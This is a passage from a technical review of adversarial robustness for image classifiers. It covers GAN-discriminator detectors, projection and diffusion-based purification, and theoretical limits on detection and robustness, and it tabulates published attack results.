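*Learning to Verify* (2026) sums up current good practice: attack each detector directly, check that the perturbations stay within the limit, and report how often the attacks succeed. Without that success rate, a detector can look good because the attacks were weak. Recent papers commonly include such tests. *USAD* (2026), for example, gives a PGD attacker full access to both networks and has it raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's suspicion score.

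An attack's success depends heavily on how it balances the two goals. *TriScore* (2026) tests a detector of unfamiliar inputs against attacks that put different weights on evasion. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, with the detection threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. Each column is a different classifier.

| Weight on evading the detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
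|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack on the classifier alone) | 77% | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| 1 | 71% | 87% | 81% | 97% |
| 4 | 24% | 15% | 20% | 22% |

With Swin-T, the detector looks strong if the attacker ignores it or puts too much weight on evading it, but almost every attack succeeds with the right weight. The paper states that the detector is not robust to this attack. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which compares changes between a classifier's layers, the detector's own robust accuracy fell to 21–23% at the same false-alarm rate. That paper also tests an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether hidden gradients were making the system look safer than it was.

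*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports better results for a detector that can be moved from one classifier to another. Four attacks on both the classifier and the detector, with ε at 8/255, cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, but the detector still had an average AUROC of 0.877. At its fixed threshold, though, it judged only 71% of images correctly.

Two things suggest that a better attack would do more damage. First, all the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and the *TriScore* results show that changing this balance can matter a lot. Second, the AUROC was lowest (0.836) against single-step FGSM and highest (0.912) against the attack with the most steps, even though more steps should make evasion easier. The longer attacks may therefore have mostly optimized for fooling the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for stronger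 adaptive attacks.

### Detectors of AI-made images

A related weakness affects detectors that check whether a model generated an image, rather than whether someone tampered with it. Some of them pass the image through an image generator's autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error. A low error suggests that the image came from that generator, because the autoencoder reproduces such images unusually well.

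In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered generated images to raise their reconstruction error. With ε at just 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of the three detectors they tested generally fell to 0.5 or below, which is no better than guessing. Attacks made with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another.

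This doesn't directly show that Defense-GAN's detector would fail, because that detector flags images with a high error. An attacker would have to lower the error instead, for example by choosing an image that the generator can reproduce.

Demchenko and colleagues also cite an earlier attack by Carlini and Farid on a classifier trained to recognise generated images. Using only a substitute network, Carlini and Farid cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22. Their attack is closer to an attack on Cowboy's detector, since a discriminator also learns to tell real images from generated ones.

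## Where should such detectors be expected to fail, even with a better GAN?

A better GAN would let Cowboy reconstruct more kinds of image, but it wouldn't correct a classifier that mislabels natural images. It wouldn't prevent false alarms either when incoming images change for reasons unrelated to an attack, and it would do little against alterations that are very small or look realistic. There is also reason to doubt such detectors in general, because detecting adversarial examples reliably is provably almost as hard as classifying them correctly.

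### What a better GAN would fix

Generators often leave out whole kinds of object. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares the objects in real and generated photographs of churches, and finds that the generator drops people, cars and fences. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) notes that generators tend to omit such objects entirely instead of drawing them badly. If Cowboy projected a street scene with such a generator, the replacement might contain no pedestrians. This would matter if the classifier had to spot people, but not if it only had to recognise churches.

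These gaps have the opposite effect on the discriminator, because its optimal score is close to 1 wherever real images are far more common than generated ones. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) uses this effect to find gaps, by training a separate discriminator against a finished generator and looking for real images with high scores. Cowboy would let such images through without cleaning, which is good because projection would ruin them. But an attacked version of one could score high for the same reason. The improved GANs in that paper missed far fewer celebrity faces than a DCGAN did, but some faces were missed by every model tested.

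Better generators should also reduce the damage that projection does to colour photographs. The remaining failures have other causes.

### Natural images that the classifier gets wrong

Before any attack, Santhanam and Grnarova's classifiers mislabelled between 3% and 22% of the test images, depending on the dataset. A detector built on a perfect GAN would still accept these images because they are real, so an attacker who is free to choose any image can submit one of them.

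An attacker who has to start from a particular image can look for a nearby image that is just as natural but that the classifier gets wrong. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) calls this an on-manifold adversarial example. It lies on the data manifold, and its true label is still the most probable one, but the classifier gives it a different one.

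To find out whether ordinary attacks stay on the manifold, they built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program generated the images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier with PGD at an ε of 0.3. For each attacked image, they then searched for the closest image the program could have made from the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbations pointed almost directly away from the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of its manifold.

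This supports Cowboy's assumption about ordinary attacks. But Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They converted an image into a latent code, changed each number in the code by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and turned the result back into an image. They used a separate generator for each class so that the true label would stay the same. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

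They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. If so, the remedy is a better classifier, and a GAN can help only by supplying training images.

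The evidence is weaker for complex images. On photographs of faces, their generators approximated the manifold poorly, and most of the on-manifold examples didn't look very realistic. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) likewise warns that generative models can behave very differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Still, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) also finds on-manifold attacks powerful, and adds that ordinary adversarial training neglects them. Attacks seem to leave the manifold only because that is the easiest way to fool a classifier.

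### Images made from scratch

An attacker may not need an original image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. For example, an attacker could make a new stop sign with an unusual font instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

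They made such images with an AC-GAN. To make a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, they fixed the generator's class label at 3 and searched for a latent code that satisfied three conditions:

- The target classifier gives the image a high probability of being an 8.
- The AC-GAN's own classifier still recognises a 3.
- The code stays near a random starting point, which keeps the search from producing the same image every time.

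Five people then labelled each image, and the attack counted as a success only if most of them saw the intended class. All three classifiers in the table had been adversarially trained.

| Dataset | Accuracy on real images | Success of PGD | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA (men and women) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

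The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because PGD had a perturbation budget but could cause any error, while the generated images had no budget but had to be classified as a chosen wrong label. The gap still shows that robustness to small perturbations is little evidence of robustness to other images. One MNIST classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error, yet generated digits fooled it 88.8% of the time. The guarantee still held, because it covers only small changes to existing digits.

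Nobody appears to have tested Cowboy on such images. Its discriminator might do well at first, since it is trained to tell generated images from real ones. People shown a real digit and one generated to fool a certified classifier picked out the generated one about 77% of the time. But this advantage shrinks as generators improve, so here a better GAN helps the attacker. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used newer generators to make high-resolution adversarial images that people couldn't tell from natural ones.

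### How robust can any classifier be?

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that every classifier's robustness is limited if a smooth generator produces the data. They assume that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times that distance.

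Any classifier divides the space of codes into regions, one per label. The proof rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum probability that must lie near the edge of a region. For two equally common classes, a flat boundary through the centre leaves the fewest codes close to it, but 68% of codes still lie within a distance of 1 from that boundary and 95% within 2.

Let $r(x)$ be the smallest change to the image $x$ that gives it a different label while keeping it within the generator's range. If no class contains more than half of the images, then

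$$P\big(r(x) \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

Setting $\eta = 2L$ gives 0.83, so a change of at most $2L$ is enough for at least 83% of images. If $L$ is 1 and the images are scaled to have the same average norm as their codes, about $\sqrt{d}$, this change is about 20% of an image's norm with 100 latent numbers, but only 2% with 10,000.

A better GAN can't remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes a perfect one. However, $r(x)$ counts any change of label, including a correct one when a 4 actually becomes a 9, so the bound applies to people as well. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision does withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

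The limit is also far above what classifiers achieve. The researchers trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 and measured how large a change it took to alter the labels of the most vulnerable quarter of its images. The table gives the largest change needed within that quarter, as a share of the average image norm.

| Classifier | Any change | Change within the generator's range |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.023% | 0.48% |
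| Wide ResNet | 0.020% | 0.59% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |

These classifiers are fragile for reasons other than the theorem, and there is plenty of room for better ones.

A second theorem in the paper shows how much perfect projection would help. If an attacker moves a generated image $x$ by a distance $\delta$, projection returns an image at most $2\delta$ from $x$. That image can have a different label only if $2\delta$ is at least $r(x)$, so the attacker needs a change of at least half of $r(x)$.

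For the VGG classifier, perfect projection would raise the first figure in the table from 0.023% to between 0.24% and 0.48%. It couldn't raise it further because the attacker can submit an image from the generator's range, which perfect projection leaves unchanged. A quarter of the images would still be vulnerable to a change of less than half a percent of the average norm.

### Detection is almost as hard as classification

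*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, with unlimited computing time, detecting adversarial images is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects:

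1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This classifier is robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. Take a clean image $x$ and an attacked version $\hat x$ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is right, since $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search is sure to find an accepted image, because $x$ itself is within reach. It may find some other image $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

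$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector accepts $x'$ and is robust at ε, so it also labels $x'$ correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect $n$ errors can correct about $n/2$.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector, so the theorem is a useful check on a detector's published results. If those results at ε imply a classifier far better than any known one at ε/2, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the results won't hold up against stronger attacks.

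The check needs the detector's robust accuracy. If a paper reports only error rates, adding them up gives a lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

Tramèr applies this theorem to a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. For attacks with an $L_2$ norm of up to 4, the detector raised false alarms on at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacks, and the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Together, the detector and classifier therefore have a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy should exist at a norm of 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

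Of the 14 published detectors examined, 12 implied a classifier better than the best available. Some gaps were small (43% against 36%), but others were as large as 75% against 30%. Most papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of the detectors.

The implied classifiers would be less surprising if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier, as it might, but Tramèr replies that the main obstacle seems to be lack of data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but falls short on new ones. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at an ε of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

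Current classifiers are a better baseline for this check today than those of 2022. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it listed 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ε of 8/255, which is the right comparison for detectors at 16/255.

Cowboy's published results don't allow this check, because they include neither ε nor the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose the CIFAR-10 detector had both rates at 16%. With the classifier's ordinary error of 22%, the robust accuracy would be at least 46%. Whether that is believable depends on ε. At 8/255 it would be, since Tramèr's best classifier had 79% at half that budget. At 26/255, even this minimum would beat the best classifier, which had 44%.

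The theorem is also about systems that reject suspicious images, whereas Cowboy cleans them and labels every input. The complete system is an ordinary classifier, so it should be compared with other classifiers at the same ε rather than at ε/2.

### Unusual images that nobody has altered

A new camera, fog or a change in lighting can alter images as much as an attack does, so a discriminator trained on a fixed set of photographs can mistake these harmless changes for attacks. A better GAN trained on the same photographs would only fit them more closely, which could make such false alarms more common.

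In the invented example of a detector with an AUROC of 92%, Cowboy's threshold flags 2.3% of real images. If a new camera lowers the average raw score of real images from 2 to 1, the same threshold flags 16%. With the CIFAR-10 accuracies from *Invert and Defend*, the system's accuracy on real images would fall from 94% to 87%. This assumes that the new camera doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

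Some detectors react to harmless changes, though there is little direct evidence that Cowboy does, apart from the real CIFAR-10 images with artefacts that scored low. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tests detectors that use reconstructions on MNIST digits with many kinds of corruption. The detectors almost always flagged the corruptions, even though these don't seem to trouble human readers. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) finds that noise, blur and changes in brightness also affect its detector's scores when they harm the classifier, and proposes using the detector to monitor such drift.

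An alarm of this kind can be useful because classifiers often mislabel corrupted images, but it isn't evidence of an attack. Smutny suggests using discriminators to find blurred or obscured images in a training set, and warns that removing too many would leave the set with too little variety.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a non-GAN detector without this problem. The detector kept an AUROC of 0.99 in a test with Gaussian noise. But the published table covers only the noise, although the test set also includes blur, snow, fog and compression. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues recommended testing every new defence on a broad set of corruptions in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019).

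Unfamiliar images can also get past a detector. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, note that models which assign a probability to each image sometimes give unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. A discriminator's score is no more predictable than these probabilities on images far from its training data. An operator can retrain the GAN or reset the threshold after buying a new camera, but can't do so in advance for a rare case that nobody has photographed.

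### Small, local and realistic changes

Detectors should be expected to miss small perturbations, because these can change the discriminator's score only slightly, and the scores of clean images already vary. The discriminator's design may make this worse. *SSD-GAN* (2020) argues that the discriminator loses an image's finest patterns in the layers that shrink the image. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) finds no such bias against fine patterns, but finds that discriminators guide the generator better on strong patterns than on weak ones. Adversarial perturbations are often both fine and weak, so either account gives a reason to expect misses. A better design could preserve fine detail, but it couldn't remove the natural variation that hides a tiny change.

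Smutny's tests on digits confirm that discriminators miss small perturbations unless the threshold is strict. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* trained a discriminator on altered faces, and removing it made no difference to the attack's success when pixel changes were tightly limited.

Real photographs contain stickers, posters and logos, so a detector with a good model of photographs should mistake many adversarial patches for ordinary objects. A patch should be easier to detect on MNIST, where no digit has a sticker.

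Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover patches, because their size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose someone adds a 5-by-5 patch to one corner of an MNIST image and then another to the opposite corner. Each step changes 25 pixels, but a single patch that covers both changes would have to fill all 784 pixels of the image.

**Rotations and other realistic changes.** A slightly rotated 7 still looks like a natural 7, so a good discriminator should give it a high score and a good generator should reproduce its angle. In Stutz and colleagues' dataset of letters, rotations of up to 90 degrees lie on the manifold by construction. A large rotation should stand out only if the training images are all upright. The remedy is again to improve the classifier. When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on the most damaging shifts, shears and rotations they could find, accuracy on ordinary test images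 improved.

Cowboy's experiments included neither patches nor rotations. Boughdiri and colleagues tested their discriminator on both, but they had trained it on labelled examples of them. No one appears to have tested an ordinary GAN discriminator on either.

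## Do diffusion models clean better than GANs?

Diffusion models damage complex images much less than GANs do, so they clean better when the attacker ignores the defence. Their early results against attackers who knew about the defence also looked excellent, but the best-known robust accuracy fell from 71% to about 46% in later tests, and to about 20% when the attacker could also predict the defender's random noise. Adversarially trained classifiers reach about 71% on the same benchmark.

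### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which covers the perturbation with random noise and then removes the noise with a network called a denoiser. Each training step adds a known amount of Gaussian noise, from faint grain to pure static, to a clean, real image, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise.

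To clean an attacked image $x_a$, DiffPure chooses a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; n$$

Here $n$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to almost 0 at $t = 1$. The denoiser then works backwards from $t$ to 0, at each step removing some of the predicted noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier labels the resulting image.

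On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mainly used $t = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, this multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack with ε = 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale changes each pixel by at most 0.06 on the −1-to-1 scale, so the noise is about five times as strong. The noise hides the perturbation but leaves the outline of an object, such as a horse, visible. At $t = 0.03$, the noise is less than twice as strong as the perturbation, much of which can remain. At $t = 0.3$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 and the image keeps only 63% of its contrast, so the denoiser has to generate many new details and may change what the image shows.

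In the experiments, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best noise level was 0.075 for an $L_\infty$ attack and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels to new positions, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure of choosing the best level.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the cleaned image and the original, but this limit is never smaller than the perturbation, so it doesn't show that cleaning brings the image closer to the original.

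Cleaning an attacked image with a diffusion model moves it further from the original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and found that their average $L_2$ distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after.

Cleaning can still help because it makes similar inputs come out more alike. If the defender uses the same noise each time, cleaning changes a horse into a slightly different horse, but the result is almost the same whether or not the image was attacked. The table shows how much of a small random change remains after cleaning, and how accurate the classifier is when a PGD attacker knows the noise in advance.

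| Noise level $t$ | Share of a small change that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 35.3% |

Yuezhang and Wei's analysis suggests that cleaning mainly shrinks changes that point away from the data manifold and largely preserves changes along it. Projection onto a GAN's range has the same weakness.

### Comparison with a search over latent codes

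A diffusion model works on the full-size image throughout, so it avoids the bottleneck of a GAN's short latent code. It is also less likely to leave out whole kinds of object, because its training loss rises if it denoises any training image badly. A GAN's training loss does not directly penalize the generator for never producing a particular image.

The difference is large on colour photographs. With DiffPure, a classifier correctly labelled 89% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 44% for Defense-GAN in *Invert and Defend*. DiffPure also worked on ImageNet, where accuracy on unattacked images was 68% to 74%, depending on the classifier.

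Nie and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, using a classifier that predicts whether the person is wearing glasses. They used the BPDA attack with ε = 16/255 and averaged its gradients over many random runs of the cleaner.

| Cleaner | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, search over latent codes | 97.8% | 10.8% |
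| GAN, encoder followed by a search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, encoder alone | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure, $t = 0.5$ | 93.8% | 90.6% |

Diffusion does clearly better in this comparison, but the attack favours it because BPDA works poorly against cleaners that change the image a lot. DiffPure changes it a lot at this noise level, and the encoder probably does too. A fair comparison would need accurate gradients for all four cleaners.

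Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81% under BPDA but only 47% when the attacker had better gradients.

They also tested a diffusion cleaner that pulls its output towards the input at each step. Without the pull, accuracy was 87.7% on unattacked images and 38.4% under attack. With a pull based on structural similarity, accuracy rose to 93.8% on unattacked images but fell to 6.9% under attack. The pull preserved the perturbation along with the content. Defense-GAN's search relies entirely on a pull towards the input.

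### How the estimates fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to get gradients through dozens of denoising steps without running out of memory. This method solves a second equation to recover the gradient, and the result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened cleaning process with fewer, larger steps. This change alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 74.4% to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and got a similar result, 45.8%.

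Randomness still protected the cleaner in these tests. Each run draws new noise, so a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Averaging gradients over many runs helps the attacker, but Yuezhang and Wei found that the averaged attack correlated only weakly (0.17) with the best attack on any single run.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed the protection of randomness by letting the attacker know the noise, and concluded that diffusion cleaners evade attacks mostly through this randomness rather than by removing perturbations. Yuezhang and Wei did the same with their own version of the cleaner.

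| Test on CIFAR-10, ε at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD through a shortened cleaning process | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, PGD with full gradients | 45.8% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, attacker knows the noise | 23.7% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacker knows the noise | 16.8% |

The last two figures understate how well a system resists attack when the attacker can't predict its random numbers. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly doesn't need to predict them. If each cleaning has a 20% chance of letting the attack through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%.

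In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and counted an attack as successful if any of several cleaned copies fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy fell below 17.2%. Some attempts to improve earlier attacks had made them worse. *DiffAttack* (2023), for example, was designed for diffusion cleaners, but Kassis and colleagues found that its extra loss terms hindered the attack once the gradients were correct.

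Cleaning several copies of an image and taking a majority vote restored part of the lost accuracy. Kassis and colleagues then brought accuracy to about zero, even with voting, by using smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. *TARO* (2026) confirms the result for two standard diffusion cleaners, which both had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although its own cleaner did substantially better. The perturbed images only have to look similar to the originals, with no limit on the perturbation's size under an ordinary norm, so these zeros aren't comparable with the figures in the table.

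Keeping the choice of cleaner secret offers little protection. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, images designed to fool one diffusion cleaner also fooled other cleaners 80.4% of the time on average, with ε at only 4/255. Those cleaners included simple filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion models.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The strongest adversarially trained classifier listed in *CLIPure* (2025), by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 70.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 24 percentage points above DiffPure's result in Lee and Kim's test. The attacks differ, but AutoAttack, which was used for the 70.9% figure, works well on ordinary classifiers. Lee and Kim used PGD on both kinds of defense and measured 66.0% for a 2021 adversarially trained classifier, 46.8% for DiffPure, and 55.8% for an improved cleaner that repeats the cleaning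 process with gradually increasing noise.

On ImageNet, whether diffusion cleaning beats adversarial training depends on the classifier. With a ResNet-50 and ε = 4/255, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 39.1% for adversarial training, 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for their improved cleaner. Larger adversarially trained networks have since reached 59.6%.

The improved cleaner may also be weaker than it looked. *Keep It Real* describes an attack on it using 64 images that it had labelled correctly. The attack reduced average accuracy on these images to 28.1%, which corresponds to 19.9% on ImageNet as a whole. The sample is small, but attacking even 64 images took two days on two A100 graphics cards.

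Most papers test few images because of these computing demands. *NADD* (2026) still uses 512 images for its strongest attacks, as Nie and colleagues did. With that many images and an accuracy near 46%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so small gains over earlier cleaners are weak evidence of improvement.

Some recent results look much better, but they were measured with attacks that can overestimate robustness. *PurSAMERE* (2026), whose cleaner uses no randomness, reports 67.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. The 67.9% was measured with BPDA, which had overestimated DiffPure by more than 30 points. Without randomness, the cleaner can't benefit from lucky noise, but BPDA may still be using poor gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate diffusion cleaners and that PGD averaged over random runs is more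 effective, but it still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its cleaner with adversarial training.

Combining cleaning with adversarial training doesn't reliably help either. Nie and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used better gradients. Adding a diffusion cleaner with $t = 0.1$ lowered a strong classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

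Diffusion models are more useful for training the classifier. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), competitive entries on RobustBench rely on adversarial training. The paper improves that training by using a diffusion model to generate extra images and teaching the classifier to imitate some of that model's internal representations. The classifier runs without the diffusion model at test time.

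### CLIPure and the limits of pixel scores

CLIPure cleans a classifier's internal description of an image instead of the image's pixels. It builds on CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image's embedding should point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of a caption that fits it. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

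One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the image's embedding in ten steps towards the embedding of an unfinished caption, "a photo of a". The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model trained on embeddings. Zhang and colleagues first reported a robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 for CLIPure-Cos, which took 14% longer to run than CLIP alone.

An appendix to the paper withdraws that result. A software setting had stopped the attack's gradients from passing through the cleaning steps. Against an attack that uses no gradients, CLIPure-Cos had an accuracy of 3.3%. According to the appendix, CLIPure-Cos had kept such high accuracy on clean images because the cleaning did very little. Its steps were so large that the embedding swung back and forth, and after ten steps it pointed almost where it had started.

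CLIPure-Diff did better against the gradient-free attack, with an average accuracy of about 59% across 13 datasets, but BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.1%. The appendix still presents it as the state of the art, which the BPDA result contradicts. The comparison with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP is also doubtful. Both score 95.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images in that comparison, but 78% and 80% elsewhere in the paper, so the test may have used ordinary CLIP by mistake.

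The paper's evidence on detection doesn't depend on the faulty attack. Zhang and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs, attacked plain CLIP, and used EDM, a strong diffusion model, to estimate how probable the clean and attacked images were. The two distributions of estimates almost coincided. In CLIP's embedding space, the gap between the clean and attacked distributions was several orders of magnitude larger.

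This weakens the case for Cowboy's detector. EDM models photographs far better than Cowboy's small GAN, yet its pixel-level probability estimates barely separate attacked images from clean ones, so a better model of pixels may not be enough to detect attacks. But this evidence isn't a direct test of a discriminator, which could respond to textures that hardly affect the overall probability.

The embeddings probably separate the images better because the attack targets CLIP and must change its embeddings to succeed. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* found a similar pattern for attacks on an image generator. Stable Diffusion's average reconstruction error was 0.004 for clean images and between 0.034 and 0.669, depending on the attack, for images designed to disrupt Stable Diffusion. A detector seems to work better when it measures something the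 attack has to change, and an attack on a classifier doesn't have to change a separate discriminator's score.

### Where GAN cleaners still have a use

Recent research on cleaning has largely moved to diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists 20 cleaners, of which 11 use diffusion and only two, Defense-GAN and APE-GAN, use GANs. All six of its cleaners from 2025 use diffusion. The list isn't complete, since it leaves out the StyleGAN2 cleaner that Serez and colleagues published in 2024. GAN discriminators still appear in new detectors such as AEGIS.

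GAN cleaners that search over latent codes are no longer clearly faster than diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for DiffPure, which is within the range of published times for Defense-GAN and far below the roughly 14 seconds estimated for Cowboy's 5,000 steps, though the hardware differed. Faster diffusion cleaners also exist. When *ADBM* tested DiffPure with deterministic denoising, robust accuracy stayed at 41% as the number of steps was cut from 100 to one, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%.

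Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, save time differently, by blurring each colour channel to weaken the perturbation and then restoring the detail with a diffusion model built for enlarging images. Their method runs on average 44 times as fast as earlier diffusion defences. In a preliminary test, converting attacked ImageNet pictures back to ordinary whole-number pixel values alone made about 38% of the attacks fail.

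A GAN that cleans in a single pass, such as APE-GAN, could still suit a device with little memory or computing power. It would work best on a narrow set of simple images, such as handwritten digits, where even Defense-GAN lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. The attacker would also have to not know about the cleaner, because cleaning that takes little computation tends to fail once an attacker plans for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read web pages as images. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.
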